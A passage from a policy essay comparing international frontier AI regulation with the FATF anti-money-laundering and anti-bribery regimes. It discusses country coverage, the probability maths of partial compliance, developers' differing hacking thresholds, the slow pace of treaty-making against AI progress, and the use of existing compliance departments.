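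The case for wider adoption is that the ability to do harm will spread. Trager and colleagues expected actors in many states to gain access to AI capable of serious harm, even if only a few could build the most advanced systems. Ansari describes one way this could happen, in which a developer trains a smaller model and lets it use more computing power on each answer, for example by trying a problem many times. An ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might then take only 10²⁴. At the chip speed and $2-an-hour price used earlier for a frontier training run, the cost of training would fall from about $140 million to $1.4 million, which a medium-sized company in Brazil could afford. Such a model would be far below the threshold in every current law.

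So the rules need to cover every capable developer, but not yet every country. The United States and China matter most for testing, frameworks and the protection of weights, followed by countries with large data centres. Nigeria would add little by adopting these duties now, though that could change if the cost of training models with dangerous abilities falls as Ansari describes.

Incident reporting is different because hospitals and banks around the world use the same few models, and a fault in one model can affect every service built on it. A hospital in Peru could learn of a fault from a report filed in Nigeria. Each additional country that collects reports helps the others, even if many never collect any.

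An agreement on frontier AI would need fewer countries than anti-money-laundering rules do, but that does not make it easier to reach. FATF could start without Nauru and pressure it later. An AI agreement that left out either the United States or China would miss a large share of developers, and other countries could hardly force either to join.

### When partial compliance is worth having

Companies pay bribes every day, so if half of them stop, bribery falls, even after some business moves to rivals. But one AI model that helped someone start an epidemic could do more harm than years of careful releases prevented.

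If each of n developers independently complies with probability q, the chance that all comply is qⁿ, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − qⁿ.

| Chance that each developer complies | 3 developers | 10 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 99% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Average compliance of 95 per cent would be an excellent result for a bank regulator, but with ten AI developers it would still leave a 40 per cent chance that at least one fails to comply. Raising compliance from 80 to 90 per cent halves the expected number of lapses but lowers the chance of at least one only from 89 to 65 per cent.

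But the table shows the chance of a lapse, and most lapses do not end in disaster. If a lapse has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, each of the ten developers adds a risk of (1 − q) × 0.01. The total risk is about 2 per cent at 80 per cent compliance and about 1 per cent at 90 per cent, so halving the lapses halves the risk, as it would with bribes. Partial compliance is nearly worthless only if a single lapse is very likely to cause a disaster, and nobody knows how likely that is.

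The table assumes that failures are independent. But developers use similar methods, and Bengio and colleagues note that separately built systems may share vulnerabilities. If one flaw affects all ten, they tend to fail together. The chance of at least one failure is then lower than in the table, but a failure is harder to contain.

Regulators can still learn less from experience about AI disasters than about bribery. Researchers could compare more than a thousand cases of foreign bribery. If the yearly risk of an AI disaster is 2 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is 82 per cent. If the risk is 1 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the rules had halved the risk. In its *Preliminary Report*, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warns that by the time evidence is clear,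 it may be too late to act on it.

Some harm from AI, like the harm from bribery, adds up over many separate acts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected yearly harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from a success. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Any safeguard that makes attacks rarer or less likely to succeed reduces the expected harm.

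The method also shows why modest help from AI can matter a lot. A break-in may need several steps to succeed in turn, so their chances multiply. If each of five steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, about 3 per cent of attempts succeed. If AI raises each chance to 70 per cent, about 17 per cent do. A safeguard that keeps one step at 50 per cent lowers that to about 12 per cent, so an incomplete safeguard is still useful.

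Fraud and most hacking therefore resemble bribery and laundering, and they are also the harms that deployers in middle-income countries are best placed to see. Pandemics and loss of control over AI systems are much less like bribery and laundering. The American state laws mainly address harms of this second kind, since they define a catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident.

### Agreement on what to test

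FATF's founders agreed on 40 Recommendations within a year because they could build on existing rules and practices. American law had required banks to identify customers since 1970. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from rich countries, had told banks to know their customers, in a statement that American officials drafted. Police and bankers also knew how to check compliance, because an inspector can open a file and see whether it contains a copy of a passport.

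No AI safety test is as simple as checking a passport. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. The review also finds no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

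Developers do not agree on where the danger begins either. Anterola and colleagues compare the hacking thresholds of three companies.

| Developer | Threshold for hacking ability, as of July 2026 | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two levels, "High" and "Critical" | What the model can do, such as running attacks on well-defended targets by itself |
| Google DeepMind | One level | The additional harm the model is likely to cause |
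| Anthropic | None; a policy revision in February 2026 dropped the category | Nothing, though the company still tests for it |

A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues think a common minimum is feasible for hacking, although their own figures are illustrative. They find too little evidence to set one for biological weapons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers also measure the added risk of a new model against different baselines. The same model may seem to add a lot of risk when compared with what people can do without AI, but almost none when compared with rival models already on sale.

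Reporting is no more uniform. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier assessment that found no developer's model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Governments have not filled the gap. The White House did not publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so a regulator in another country, such as Brazil, cannot copy it.

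On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a shared measure in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower figure means better prediction. Companies could agree not to go below a given perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own figures in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which welcomes the idea but finds three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. One is that it covers only the first stage of training, before the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code. Another is that OpenAI took its measurements on its own private code, so other companies cannot repeat them unless it shares the data.

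The best reply to this is that FATF did not wait for scientific agreement either. It had no evidence that its 40 rules would reduce laundering, and later evidence has been disappointing. Police and bankers agreed on procedures, and AI developers largely agree on procedures too. In a comparison by METR that Anterola and colleagues cite, all 12 published safety policies had some mechanism for holding the company accountable, and nine set capability thresholds. Governments could adopt a common rule on publishing frameworks, securing model weights and reporting incidents without first agreeing on how dangerous a model may be.

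Such a rule would spread as easily as FATF's did, and would have the same weakness. Assessors could confirm that a developer had run a test and recorded the result. That would be enough to grade technical compliance but far from enough to grade effectiveness, because two honest assessors might disagree on whether the test was any good.

### Decades of diplomacy, months of progress

The older regimes spread slowly. The table shows how long each took to reach a common international standard and then active enforcement, which means the sharp rise in American cases around 2005 for bribery and FATF's first blacklist for money laundering. Money laundering has two possible starting points because the United States required banks to identify customers in 1970 but did not make laundering a crime until 1986.

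| | Bribery, from the 1977 law | Laundering, from the 1970 law | Laundering, from the 1986 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standard | 20 years (1997) | 20 years (1990) | 4 years (1990) |
| Active enforcement | 28 years (about 2005) | 30 years (2000) | 14 years (2000) |
| Same stages for AI, counting from the EU's 2024 Act | 2044 and 2052 | 2044 and 2054 | 2028 and 2038 |

Reaching nearly every country took longer still. The network described by FATF (2019) covered more than 200 countries by 2019, 33 years after the first law against laundering. The dates in the table depend on what counts as the beginning, and two regimes are too few to establish a normal speed. But even at the fastest pace in the table, active enforcement of AI rules would start 12 years from now.

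AI changes much faster than that. METR estimates the "time horizon" of AI models. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a human expert an hour. METR (2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If governments negotiated for four years at that rate, there would be nearly seven doublings, and the time horizon of the latest models would grow from one hour to 116 hours, almost three working weeks. Over 20 years there would be 34 doublings, too many for the calculation to be meaningful.

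Progress may since have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's perplexity figures to calculate that improvement since early 2026 has been about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so the jump may be delayed progress arriving all at once. If so, the rate should fall again. Even at the slower rate, AI progress is much faster than treaty-making.

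Tests also become obsolete. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A treaty that had named the January version as its official test would have needed amending within four months.

Procedural requirements stay useful much longer than numerical thresholds. Banks still have to identify their customers more than 50 years after the 1970 law, though many customers now open accounts by phone. A duty to report an AI incident within 72 hours could last as long. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations probably won't, because developers can build more capable models with less training. Legislators could leave such thresholds to a regulator who can change them quickly, as the EU partly does by letting the Commission designate additional models.

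The comparison is therefore weakest on timing. Anti-bribery rules that took 20 years to arrive would still be useful, because there would still be bribes to prevent. An AI rule that took as long might arrive after the most dangerous developments, or after the technology had changed so much that the rule applied to the wrong companies.

### What made FATF work

Governments have often wanted to copy FATF. The 2011 US strategy for cyberspace cited it as a model for cooperation against cybercrime. The political scientist Anja Jakobi argues in *Global Networks against Crime* (2015) that FATF is hard to copy because it depended on conditions that rarely occur together.

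The United States had few alternatives to sponsoring FATF. American banks complained about paperwork that their foreign competitors avoided, and much of the drug money was going abroad. The United States tried agreements with individual governments, but some refused to help because American drug law included the death penalty, and Congress resisted treaties with the Bahamas and Mexico. Legal assistance treaties would not have changed how foreign banks worked anyway. The United States therefore had strong reasons to support a new organisation, and the money and experts to do so.

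The organisation could then keep its members committed. It began as an agreement among a few like-minded states with the largest financial markets, which later pressed the rules on others. Banks did most of the monitoring at their own expense. Every warning carried the risk of losing access to those markets. Governments also found that customer records helped them enforce sanctions and trace tax evasion, so they had reason to keep supporting the system whether or not it caught launderers.

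Jakobi contrasts this with the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds to keep rebel groups from selling them. Venezuela openly broke the scheme's rules but never faced harsh sanctions, partly because the scheme could not cut anyone off from finance.

AI meets some of these conditions. Cloud companies could monitor customers as banks do, and chip-exporting countries could threaten to withhold chips. Records of who rents chips would also help governments enforce trade controls, which might keep them interested in the scheme. But no country is leading the effort as the United States did against laundering, partly because AI development is concentrated in a few companies. The United States needed other governments' help against laundering because the money left the country. It can deal with most frontier developers at home, so it has less reason to build an international organisation. It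 can't reach Chinese developers this way, and China is unlikely to join an organisation that the United States and its allies designed.

Trager and colleagues accept that their certification scheme may have to start with a small group and expand, as FATF did. Their proposal to make trade restrictions a condition of membership would supply some of the commitment Jakobi describes, but not the sponsor. Jakobi also expects other states to view new networks like this more critically, now that they have seen what joining one can involve.

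### Compliance departments that already exist

One reason AI safety obligations might spread faster is that the older regimes had to create many of their own institutions. Financial intelligence units, for example, started as a by-product of the first AML laws. They formed an international association, the Egmont Group, in 1995, but FATF's Recommendations did not mention them until 2003, 13 years after the first version.

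AI rules can build on existing compliance systems. Large companies in Brazil and Nigeria already have compliance officers, whistleblower hotlines and supplier questionnaires, and their auditors know how to test whether staff follow a written policy. New York has put its frontier AI office inside its financial regulator, and central banks elsewhere could take on similar work. The major developers were also publishing safety frameworks before California's law took effect.

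This could make the equivalent gap for AI much shorter than the 14 years between the 1986 laundering law and the first blacklist, at least for duties that resemble existing ones. It also carries a risk, because the same departments have long experience of producing documents that satisfy an inspector but change little.

Existing staff also lack the expertise for the duties that matter most. A bank's compliance officer could learn in a day to log an AI failure and notify the developer, but a ministry cannot retrain its bank examiners to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Incident reporting and supplier checks could therefore spread among middle-income countries within a few years, much faster than AML rules did. Serious testing of frontier models will probably stay with a few governments while specialists are scarce.
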